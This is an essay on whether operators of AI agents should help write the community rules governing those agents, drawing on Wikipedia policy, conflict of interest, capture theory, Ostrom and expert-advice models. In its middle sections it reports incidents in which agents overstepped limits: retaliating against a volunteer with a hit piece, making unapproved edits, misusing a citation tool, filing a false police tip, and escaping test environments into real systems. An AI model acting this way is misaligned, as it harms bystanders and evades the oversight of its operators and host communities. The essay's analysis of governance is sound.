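# When the people who run AI agents help write the community rules for those agents

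## Agents, their operators and communities that write their own rules

The participants in Wikipedia, most open-source software projects and many of the groups that set the internet's technical standards write their own rules. A community here means the people, mostly unpaid, who maintain a shared site, codebase or forum and set its rules. These communities now have to decide whether an AI agent may edit a page or submit code, who has to approve it first, and who cleans up after a mistake. Some people in these discussions run or sell AI agents. They tend to know things about agents that the volunteers do not, and they gain if the rules are loose.

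### Agents, operators and developers

An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as logging in to a site and editing an article, or submitting code. A chatbot that drafts a paragraph for someone to paste into an article is not acting as an agent, because a person makes the edit. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set four conditions instead of choosing one: the system works with little supervision, breaks a broad goal into steps, can change things outside itself, and handles vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, a system had to be able to use outside tools at least three times on its own and have permission to write to a computer as well as read from it.

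Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* describes an agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for the Python programming language. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the project, rejected the code, the agent reportedly published an article attacking him.

Agents differ from the traditional bots that have edited Wikipedia for many years, each of which follows a script for a task that can be described in advance. Wikipedia's bot policy requires anyone who wants to run a bot to state precisely what it will do. This is easy for a script that renames categories but hard for an agent, which is meant to work out its own steps. Much of the older evidence comes from bots, and this difference limits how far it applies to agents.

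An operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and can stop it. An operator may be a single hobbyist. Gizmodo reported that one man, Jacobs, ran TomWikiAssist, an agent that Wikipedia's editors banned. A developer is the company that makes the underlying model, as Anthropic makes Claude. There are few developers and many operators. Nearly all the products in the index by Staufer and colleagues use models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Most products in the index do not, by default, disclose that they are AI to the people they deal with. A community may therefore not know that it is dealing with an agent, or who operates it.

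One company can both develop and operate an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless case in which Anthropic put its own model in charge of a small office vending machine and the agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A more serious case involved Wikipedia. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, published an investigation of agents that it attributed to OpenAI. According to *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026), a news story for The Record, the investigation found that the agents had attempted edits without the disclosure and approval that Wikipedia requires of bots, had tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites, and had made millions of automated requests. OpenAI did not respond to The Record's questions. By the foundation's account, OpenAI had built the models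 and was also running the agents, so Wikipedia's volunteers would have had to deal with OpenAI as the operator.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act's definitions of these parties: a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. One firm can be both. But the Act's "deployer" excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist who runs an agent on a wiki for fun would probably fall outside the term. The hobbyist is still an operator, and volunteers have to undo the agent's edits whether or not it was run for money.

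Gardhouse and colleagues divide the parties further, adding a "system provider" between the maker of the model and the deployer. A firm that sells a coding agent built on someone else's model is a system provider. It counts as an operator when it runs the agent on its own machines and can switch it off. Even when it only sells the agent, it has a commercial stake in what communities allow. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between these parties. An operator may be sincere when he tells a community that he doesn't know why his agent acted as it did.

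### Three ways of making a rule

Wikipedia makes its policies by open discussion. Editors can settle a contested question through a request for comment, in which anyone may argue for or against a proposal and an editor then judges the consensus and closes the discussion. A 2022 request for comment produced the rule, now part of Wikipedia's bot policy, that most articles created in bulk must cite at least one independent and reliable source with significant coverage of the subject. In March 2026 Wikipedia adopted a rule against article text generated by language models, with 40 in favour and two against, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*. In a closer discussion of the same size, a few participants with a stake in the result could change it. According to the bot policy, consensus among a few people on a quiet page has often caused trouble once the wider community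 noticed.

Open-source projects are less democratic. Anyone may copy and change the code, but only the maintainers decide what goes into the official version. They usually also write the rules for contributors, often in a short file kept with the code. A contributor who dislikes a rule can argue against it or copy the code and start a rival version, which is a lot of work. This arrangement is quick and takes little effort, but when a company that sells coding agents employs a maintainer, the same person may have a stake in a rule, write it and apply it.

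The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, decides by rough consensus. The group has to answer objections, but it does not need unanimity and does not hold formal votes. According to *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), the chair of a working group should ask who cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group then considers each objection, and may change the proposal or conclude that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. If the chair judges that the group has honestly weighed the objection, the work goes ahead even if the objector still disagrees, but the objector can appeal.

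Resnick argues that rough consensus should depend on whether objections have been answered, rather than on how many people are on each side. A hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of it if nobody has answered the five, while five in favour and a hundred against may reach it if the objections have been answered. This is partly because the IETF has participants but no members, so nobody could say who would get a vote. He also rules out bargains in which two camps each drop their objections to the other's proposal, because that leaves two problems unanswered instead of one. He concedes that the IETF had in practice been drifting towards plain voting.

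In principle, this is a good defence against a company that fills a meeting with its staff. It protects less against a chair who has a stake in the outcome, because so much depends on the chair's judgment. People with a stake in the outcome are a normal part of such work. The IETF deliberately recruits people who build the products its standards govern, and Resnick's document gives his affiliation as Qualcomm, the chip maker. Some other bodies give seats directly to companies, including the Agentic AI Foundation, where firms that make agents have seats.

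### Conflict of interest

Someone has a conflict of interest when a private stake could sway a judgment they owe to others, whether or not it does. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline compares this to a judge married to one of the parties in a case. She should not hear the case even though she might rule fairly, and deciding this doesn't require assessing her character.

The guideline distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias. A volunteer who detests machine-written prose may be biased about agents without having a conflict, since beliefs and desires alone do not create one. An operator who has a conflict may still be fair, but he may also misjudge his own fairness. According to the guideline, editors with a conflict are sometimes unaware of whether it has influenced them. Personal, political and academic ties count as well as financial ones, which matters for agents because a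 hobbyist who has spent his weekends building one has something to lose from a ban.

Saying that an operator has a conflict of interest therefore describes his situation and doesn't accuse him of anything. Discussions go better when both sides understand this. An operator who takes the phrase as an insult will defend his honesty, which nobody had questioned, and the community will learn nothing about his stake.

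### Capture

Capture is an outcome in which rules, or their enforcement, have come to serve the regulated party rather than the people the rules exist to protect. The idea owes much to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

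Stigler looked at who gained from the rules. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Stigler found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (trucks competed badly over long distances, so the railways had less to fear), and where more of the roads had a good surface. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This pattern is consistent with farmers and railways getting the rules they wanted, but a legislature that cared only about its roads would also consider how well they were surfaced.

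In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) consider this sort of inference far too easy. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will almost always find some. They define capture as the process, or the result, by which regulation repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should show three things.

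1. What the public interest requires, in terms definite enough that others could prove the account wrong.
2. A shift in the rule away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose a wiki stops requiring agents to label their edits after an operator argued against labels. To call this capture, a critic would first have to explain why labels served readers and volunteers, and others could reply that they did not. She would then have to show that the change hurt readers and volunteers and helped operators, and that the operator knowingly pushed for it and influenced the outcome. If the volunteers dropped the labels because nobody read them, the operator benefited from the change but did not cause it.

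Motive is not a substitute for the third item. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the end of federal railway regulation, because the regulator would come to share the railways' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested man predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as evidence of capture itself.

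Capture also comes in degrees. Weakly captured rules still leave the public better off than no rules would, while strongly captured rules are bad enough that the public would do better scrapping or replacing them. Stigler mostly had in mind industries that wanted regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add a "corrosive" kind of capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is the obvious danger with agents, but operators could also use rules to keep out rivals. A large operator, for example, might welcome an approval process so expensive that hobbyists give up.

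The stricter test will miss some real cases of capture, as its proponents accept. They find the third item hard to prove even for the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry to the airline business for decades and comes closest to meeting their standard. A volunteer community that cannot demand a company's internal emails will hardly ever prove intent, so it should be slow to allege capture. It can still limit what an interested participant may decide without waiting for proof, because a conflict of interest is reason enough, and the community can show that one exists as soon as it knows who runs or sells what.

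### Five roles for an operator

An operator can take part in making a rule in at least five ways. The table illustrates each with the same imaginary rule, that agents must label their edits.

| Role | What the operator does | With a rule on labelling edits |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Supplies facts and answers questions | Reports how many of the agent's edits turned out to be wrong |
| Commenter | Argues for or against the rule | Argues that labels lead people to undo good edits |
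| Drafter | Writes the text that others discuss | Chooses the wording, including what counts as an edit |
| Decider | Settles whether the rule passes | Closes the discussion, or accepts the change as a maintainer |
| Enforcer | Applies the rule to particular cases | Chooses between a warning and a block for an unlabelled edit |

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, approving a single bot involves most of these roles. The operator states what the bot will do, whether it runs by itself, how often and how fast. Other editors comment. The Bot Approvals Group, a set of technically skilled editors whom the community has approved for the job, usually orders a short trial and then decides. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval. One person can hold several roles, and the operator of a bot with an administrator's powers must also be an administrator.

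An operator has the same stake in a rule whatever her role in making or enforcing it. A labelling rule that would take her an hour a day would do so whether she gives evidence about it or closes the discussion on it. But her role affects how many other people stand between her preference and the result. Others can check a witness's figures and answer a commenter's arguments. They can amend a drafter's text, although busy volunteers tend to argue about the words in front of them and may not notice what the draft leaves out. They can only appeal a decider's ruling. An enforcer works case by case, often with nobody watching, and can apply a strict rule loosely without changing its text.

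The order is approximate. A decider binds everyone at once, while an enforcer acts on only one case at a time, so the top two rungs could arguably change places. A witness may also have more influence than a place on the bottom rung implies if nobody else has the facts.

Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline calls a conflict "potential" while a person is not in a position where they must make the judgment, and "actual" once they are. By that standard, an operator who testifies or comments has a potential conflict, and one who decides or enforces has an actual one. An operator who drafts rules falls somewhere in between, because choosing the words involves some judgment. Under the same guideline, paid editors may propose changes on an article's discussion page if they declare their interest, but they must not review the articles affected. It is less clear whether a similar limit suits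 people who run agents, because a community may need their knowledge at every stage, from writing the first draft to spotting violations each day. Which of these roles should an operator have, and under what conditions?

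## What operators know, and why they claim a say

Operators have two arguments for taking part. The first is that they know facts about their agents that nobody else can find out, which makes them useful even when the volunteers can't stand them. The second is that they have to follow the rules the community writes, so it is only fair to give them a say, though the strength of this argument depends a good deal on who the operator is.

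### What an operator can see

Any volunteer can inspect the work an agent leaves on a shared site, such as an edit or a proposed code change. The operator can also see how the agent came to make it.

| What the operator has | What volunteers see instead | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions given to the agent | The resulting edit or code | Did the operator ask for this? |
| Logs of each step the agent took | The steps that touched their own site | What else did the agent try, and where? |
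| The model and its version | An account name | Did the trouble start with an update? |
| Failure rates over many runs | The failures somebody happened to catch | How many edits need a human check? |
| The cost of running and supervising the agent | Their own hours of cleaning up | Would a review requirement drive careful operators away? |
| Tests of which restrictions the agent follows | Whether it broke a rule on one occasion | Can the agent obey the rule as drafted? |

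Few operators have all of this, though a developer that runs its own agents comes closest. A hobbyist who rents a model has his own instructions and logs, but he may not notice when the developer updates the model, and a few hundred runs give him only a rough estimate of how often it fails.

The last row is probably the most useful to anyone drafting a rule. Software can enforce some restrictions. For instance, an agent whose tools can only read pages will have a hard time editing them. Other restrictions exist only as written instructions, which the model has to interpret, and volunteers can't easily tell which kind they are writing.

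A mishap at Anthropic illustrates the problem. In July 2026 the company was having one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a police tip form to claim it had seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description.

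The police couldn't tell whether somebody had asked for the false tip, but Anthropic could see the gap in the instructions. The ban on "anything destructive" had left the model to judge what was destructive. A wiki that forbids agents to make "disruptive" edits would rely on the same sort of judgment. An operator who has seen an instruction fail this way can warn the volunteers before they adopt a rule with the same weakness.

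Operators can also look for failures before a community encounters them. In *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), Bri Frost of Cloud Range recommends testing an agent in a realistic setting, with some vague or badly written prompts, before giving it any credentials. The tester would check whether the agent stays within its permissions, tries to get round restrictions, and turns to a person when a task goes beyond its remit. Volunteers would like to know the results, but they cannot run such tests on somebody else's agent.

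### Investigating from the outside

The Wikimedia Foundation's investigation of agents it believes OpenAI ran gives an idea of how much a host can learn without the operator's help. The foundation began the investigation after reports of similar activity on other sites, and Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, published the findings on 5 October 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes her statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, practice pages that general readers do not see. A few changed the settings of the citation tool, apparently to fetch outside data through it. Agents also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. Others left notes there about their tasks, but the foundation found no sign that they had used its systems to coordinate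 or that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The agents' traffic may have done more harm than their edits. Besides the millions of automated requests, they sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, the public search tool for the database of facts behind Wikipedia. The foundation said this "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out during the outage and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

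The foundation could read its own records of edits and requests, but it had to infer who ran the agents and, without seeing their instructions, what the changes to the citation tool were for. OpenAI could answer both questions much more directly from its logs. Finding the cause of the outage would probably require records from both sides, to match the agents' queries against the load on the servers.

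All this came nearly five months after the outage, even though the organisation has its own security teams. Deckelmann said she was concerned about the "difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Greig reports that the foundation also warned that many web platforms may lack the staff or money for such an investigation. A wiki with three volunteer administrators would probably never have identified a suspect.

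OpenAI's replies added little. It told Reuters that it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti also obtained a comment, in which OpenAI said that its ongoing investigation had not established that its activity affected Wikimedia in May (*OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia*, 2026). That is compatible with the foundation's "may have", but leaves open whether OpenAI had examined its May traffic and found it harmless, or had not yet examined it.

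Outsiders had already reconstructed a larger episode on a much smaller site. DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the ten years before agents began posting there. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The agents had used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service. Anyone can pick such a name or rent such a server, so these clues alone could not prove who the operator was. OpenAI then acknowledged the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

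Fortune (2026) says that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees were right, OpenAI had the facts that the wiki's owners needed and did not share them. An operator invited to discuss rules could still withhold such facts, so a community needs to ask for specific information and not rely only on what the operator volunteers.

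### How well operators know their own agents

Operators may also not know what their agents have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the police tip, groups Claude's unintended actions into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits in the tool it used to fetch pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency.

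The false tip was dated 18 July. Bot Mutiny reports that Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour, which comes close to admitting that the monitoring had not been reliable before.

An earlier search of Anthropic's records had also missed an incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and that it found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment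 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant set. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

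OpenAI has had the same difficulty. Its agents accessed a New South Wales government website in June, but the company did not discover this until 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that the review that found the access covers 50 petabytes of data. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*.

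These are two very large operators, and Anthropic's cases came from evaluations and internal use, so they are weak evidence about a hobbyist with one agent. A hobbyist could probably read a week's logs in an evening, but might not. Operators of any size can have records without knowing what is in them. If an operator says "We have no evidence of a problem", the statement means little unless the operator also says what it searched and when.

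A community can therefore ask an operator better questions than whether its agents behave, such as which accounts they used on the site in May or how many of their last 500 edits a person checked. It can also help the operator search its data. The Wikimedia Foundation published a list of the suspect edits, which gives OpenAI particular events to look for in its 50 petabytes.

Volunteers know some things better than the operator does. Anthropic judged that its cases had minimal real-world impact, but the police department that received one of the false submissions was plainly annoyed. Anthropic also left the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders have trouble checking the company's estimate of the harm as a result. An operator is a better source on what an agent did than on how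 it affected other people. It may also benefit from giving a reassuring answer, a problem economists have studied using formal models of biased advice.

### The argument from fairness

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared a resource for generations without ruining it, such as Swiss villagers with common pastures and Spanish farmers with common irrigation canals. She identified eight "design principles" that the lasting arrangements tended to have. One is that most people affected by the working rules can take part in changing them.

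Her reasoning was largely practical and close to the argument from knowledge. People who use a resource and deal with each other every day can adjust the rules to fit local conditions. Her reasoning rests on which institutions lasted, so it doesn't establish that everyone affected by a rule has a right to help write it. But it fits a common idea of fairness, since people resent rules that others made for them without listening.

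Participation also matters because few AI agents announce themselves, so a community depends heavily on operators to come forward. An operator who thinks a rule is absurd, and never had a chance to say so, can keep running an agent under an ordinary-looking account. The same operator may follow a rule he argued against if he saw the volunteers consider his objection. This is perhaps the best argument for letting operators help write the rules, although nobody seems to have tested it on people who run agents.

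### Does an uninvited operator belong?

Being affected by a rule cannot be enough to earn a say in writing it, because a rule against poaching affects poachers more than anyone. Another of Ostrom's principles is that a group should have clear boundaries, so that everyone knows who may use the resource. The Spanish farmers she studied owned land along the canals and had duties to maintain them.

Wikipedia's boundaries are much looser, since anyone may read it and almost anyone may edit. Unlike grazing a pasture, reading an article leaves no less for the next person, but server capacity and volunteers' time can run short. In slides for a group of internet researchers, the Wikimedia Foundation reported a 50% rise in bandwidth use since January 2024, under the heading "The Problem with Bots". An operator whose agents send millions of requests is using up a shared resource in Ostrom's sense, even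 if he has never spoken to a volunteer.

*Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) describes AI firms as extracting from Wikipedia at industrial scale and turning volunteer labour into proprietary models worth billions. On that view, the firms are more like outsiders exploiting a commons than members who share it. This seems right about agents run without disclosure or approval. It fits badly with a long-standing editor who builds an agent to repair broken links, because she was a member of the community before she was an operator.

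A community could base membership on conduct. An operator who says who he is, follows the existing rules while arguing for different ones, and repairs his agent's mistakes has taken on some of a member's duties. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs, whose agent Wikipedia's editors banned, objected to their trying to find out who operated it. According to Malwarebytes, the agent had made the same complaint, writing that the editors should have asked about its edits instead of about the agent itself. But a community can't admit someone to its discussions as a member while he objects to its asking who he is.

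The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on whether operators belong to the community. By the test above, OpenAI was not a member of Wikipedia's community when the agents arrived, but the foundation still needed OpenAI's logs. Volunteers can question outsiders closely without giving them any part in the decision.

### No one should judge their own case

An old legal maxim, that no one should be the judge in their own case, weighs against Ostrom's principle. A well-known English example is Dr Bonham's Case of 1610. The College of Physicians in London could fine people who practised medicine without its licence, and it kept half the money. The judge Edward Coke objected that the college was acting as both judge and party.

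If the maxim that no one should judge their own case applied to all rule-making, it would exclude nearly everyone who understands the issue being decided. James Madison accepted the maxim in the tenth of the *Federalist* papers (1787) because interest biases judgment, but he pointed out that legislators are themselves parties to many of the questions they settle. Wikipedia's volunteers also have a stake in a rule on agents, because a strict one saves them work.

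The maxim restricts judging, but a party to a lawsuit may still give evidence and argue. An operator can therefore be a witness or a commenter without violating it. An operator can also draft rules, provided that other people can amend the text and must approve it. The two principles agree on these three roles, at least for operators who count as members.

Ostrom's principle supports giving affected members a real part in changing the rules, but the maxim that no one should judge his own case counts against letting an interested person settle the matter. How badly the two conflict depends on how the community decides. An operator who is one of 42 people in a request for comment has a small share in the result, and the others can outweigh him. An operator who closes the discussion, or who accepts the new rule as a project's only maintainer, comes much closer to judging his own case.

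The conflict of interest is clearest in enforcement, because it deals with particular cases. An administrator who decides whether to block her own agent is judging her own case, which is what Coke complained of. Ruling on a competitor's agent is not much better, since she may gain from blocking it. Yet Ostrom also found that in lasting commons, the people who watch for violations are often the users themselves or answer to them, so keeping operators out of enforcement entirely would go against Ostrom's evidence.

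One of Ostrom's cases suggests a way to combine the two principles. Around Valencia, the farmers on each irrigation canal elect an official called a syndic, and the syndics of several canals sit together as a court for water disputes. The farmers keep their say over the rules, but when a dispute concerns one canal, its syndic takes no part in the decision because he has the closest interest in it. The other syndics know about irrigation and can decide without him. This would be harder in a small software project, where the operator may be the only maintainer who understands agents.

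## How much a community can learn from an interested expert

A community that listens to an operator but keeps the decision for itself has to judge how much to believe him. Most economic work on this problem starts from the Crawford–Sobel model, set out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, an expert with a stake in the decision can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies, and his advice becomes more informative as his interests come closer to the listener's. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works out a simple version for investors and their financial advisers, and its formulas apply equally well to a wiki and an operator.

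### An operator recommends a limit

Suppose a wiki wants to cap the number of edits that agents make each day. The possible limits run from 0, which bars agents altogether, to 1, which is the highest limit that could ever suit the community, say 1,000 edits a day. The best limit for the community, x, depends on facts such as how often the agents make mistakes. The operator knows x, but the volunteers know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

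The operator wants a limit of x + b, where b is his bias, the distance between the limit he wants and the one that is best for the community. The term doesn't imply prejudice. If his bias is 0.05 and 300 edits a day would be best, he wants 350. He recommends a limit, but he faces no penalty for whatever he recommends, and nobody can check it. The volunteers, who know b, then set the limit they think best.

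Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit adopted and the limit it wanted, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. Without advice, the volunteers do best to choose 0.5, which gives them an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root of that is about 0.29, a typical error of about 290 edits a day.

### Why only ranges get through

If the volunteers believed the operator's figure, an operator who knew that 0.30 was best would say 0.35 and get what he wanted. If they expected this and subtracted 0.05, he would say 0.40. Any code with a separate message for each value of x fails in the same way, because the same operator can send the message that means 0.35.

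A vaguer claim can still be believed because the operator can then exaggerate only by a large step, which may take him further than he wants to go. Suppose he can say "low", "middle" or "high", and the volunteers respond to each with the midpoint of the range it stands for. At the boundary between two ranges he must be indifferent between the two messages, so the limit he wants there must be halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundary is c and the ranges below and above it have widths w and v, the midpoints are c − w/2 and c + v/2, and halfway between them is c + (v − w)/4. The operator wants c + b, where b is his bias, so v must equal w + 4b, which makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

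This limits how many ranges can fit. If the lowest has width w, N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N ranges fit only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. Two ranges fit only if 4b is below 1, so the operator can convey nothing once his bias b reaches 1/4.

With a bias of 0.05, the expression comes to 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three fit. Their widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The volunteers respond with limits of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An operator who knows that 0.10 is best wants 0.15. If he says "low", he gets 0.07. If he says "middle", he gets 0.30, which is further from 0.15, so he truthfully says "low".

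A range of width w adds w³/12 to the community's expected loss, because x falls in it with probability w and the average squared error inside it is w²/12. The three ranges add about 0.0002, 0.0031 and 0.0126. Their total, about 0.016, is less than a fifth of the loss without advice, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the top range. The volunteers learn much more when an operator who wants loose rules recommends a strict rule than when that operator recommends a loose one.

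Three ranges are the best case. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that the model always has another stable outcome, in which the operator's statements carry no information and the volunteers rightly ignore them. Both sides would prefer the most informative outcome, and economists usually assume they reach it. The theorem that outcomes with ranges exist still holds, though its original proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

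The volunteers' suspicion hurts the operator too. His expected loss is the community's 0.016 plus the square of his bias, or about 0.018. His bias doesn't get him a looser limit on average, because the volunteers allow for it when they interpret what he says. If he could commit to telling the exact truth, his loss would fall to 0.0025 and the community's to zero.

### When letting the operator decide works better

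If the community lets the operator set the limit, he chooses x + b. The limit reflects everything he knows but is always too high by b, so the community loses b². With a bias of 0.05, it loses 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it loses by listening to him and then deciding for itself.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that this holds well beyond the example. A person who relies on a better-informed expert does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to that person's uncertainty. The table gives the community's expected loss at three levels of bias. The last column is for an operator who decides freely up to a cap the community set in advance.

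| Bias | What advice conveys | Loss with advice | Loss if the operator decides | Loss if he decides under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Three ranges, cut at 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | Two ranges, cut at 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

With a bias of 0.2, "low" means below 0.1 and "high" means anything else, so the advice is nearly useless nine times out of ten. The community still does better to let the operator decide than to rely on his advice. With a bias of 0.3, he can convey nothing, and the community does better to guess 0.5 than to let him decide. Guessing becomes the better choice at about 0.29, the typical error of an uninformed guess. Between 0.25 and 0.29, the community can learn nothing from what he says but still does better to let him decide.

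These thresholds depend on how much the volunteers already know. Suppose they have watched agents for a year and are sure that the best limit lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Guessing 0.5 then gives them an average loss of about 0.0008, while letting an operator with a bias of only 0.05 decide would give them a loss of 0.0025. The argument for letting an operator decide is strongest when a community is new to agents, but such a community is also least able to judge the operator's bias.

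Ottaviani gives the best cap as 1 − b, a result he credits to Bengt Holmström. With a bias of 0.3, the operator may choose any limit up to 0.7. The cap constrains him mainly when x is high, where it stops him from overshooting. It works better than either his advice or an uninformed guess whenever his bias is below 0.5, so it can be useful to give even a strongly biased operator some discretion. However, the community needs a fair idea of his bias to set the cap correctly.

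Dessein found that keeping a veto over an expert's proposals usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* describes a setting where a veto works better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict, because the expert drops poor proposals that he would otherwise have carried out. This result holds only if poor proposals are common enough. Marino's setting is probably closer to a wiki that approves bots one at a time, since an operator who expects a refusal may never submit a bad bot.

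Delegation may also change what the expert learns. Deimen and Szalay (2017) model an expert who chooses what to study. If he will make the decision himself, he studies what matters to him, but if he has to persuade somebody else, he may study what is useful to both of them. When he does, they find that listening to him works better than delegating to him. An operator with the final say might measure how many edits his agent completes but not the hours volunteers spend on repairs.

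### What the model leaves out

Volunteers rarely know an operator's bias. If they let the operator decide, thinking the bias is 0.05 when it is really 0.3, they lose 0.09, which is more than they would have lost by ignoring the operator.

Advice can be more useful when the listener doesn't know which way the adviser is biased. Ottaviani considers an adviser who is equally likely to want the figure too high or too low by b, as when nobody knows whether a large operator wants loose limits for itself or strict ones to burden hobbyists. The listener can then take any recommendation between b and 1 − b at face value, since the exaggerations cancel out on average. With b at 0.2, the community loses about 0.029, less than half the 0.061 it would lose if it knew which way the adviser leaned. This is a weak argument against disclosing the adviser's stake, though, because most operators presumably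 want looser limits and the volunteers can guess that.

The operator in the basic model also knows x exactly. Ottaviani instead supposes that the adviser's information is right with probability t and otherwise worthless. An operator with a bias of 0.2 then has to be right more than 80% of the time to convey anything. If he is right only half the time and the community lets him decide, it loses about 0.10, which is more than it would lose by guessing. Since even large operators have missed serious incidents in their own records, inaccurate information may matter as much as bias.

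An operator may recommend the same limit to many wikis without knowing which of them will discount it. In Ottaviani's model, if half the wikis take the figure at face value, an operator with a bias of 0.05 can overstate it by 0.10. The wary wikis subtract 0.10 and learn the truth, while the trusting ones lose 0.01 each, four times what they would lose if every wiki took the figure at face value.

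The basic model has a single round of advice, but operators and volunteers may deal with each other for years. An operator who expects to return next month has a reason to protect his reputation, and the volunteers can compare his last forecast with what happened. Ottaviani treats repeat business as a motive for good advice, but notes that other economists have found that even advisers who care only about their professional standing can distort their advice.

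The losses also cover only the operator and the community, not others such as readers or other users of the same servers. Suppose the best limit for everyone is 0.15 below the best one for the community. With a bias of 0.05, the public's loss is then 0.040 if the operator decides and 0.038 if the operator only advises, so the large advantage of delegation disappears. Squaring the losses is another simplification, because it makes a limit that is too loose no worse than one that is equally too strict. That might be acceptable for a wiki that can restore a deleted page in seconds, but not for one whose servers keep crashing.

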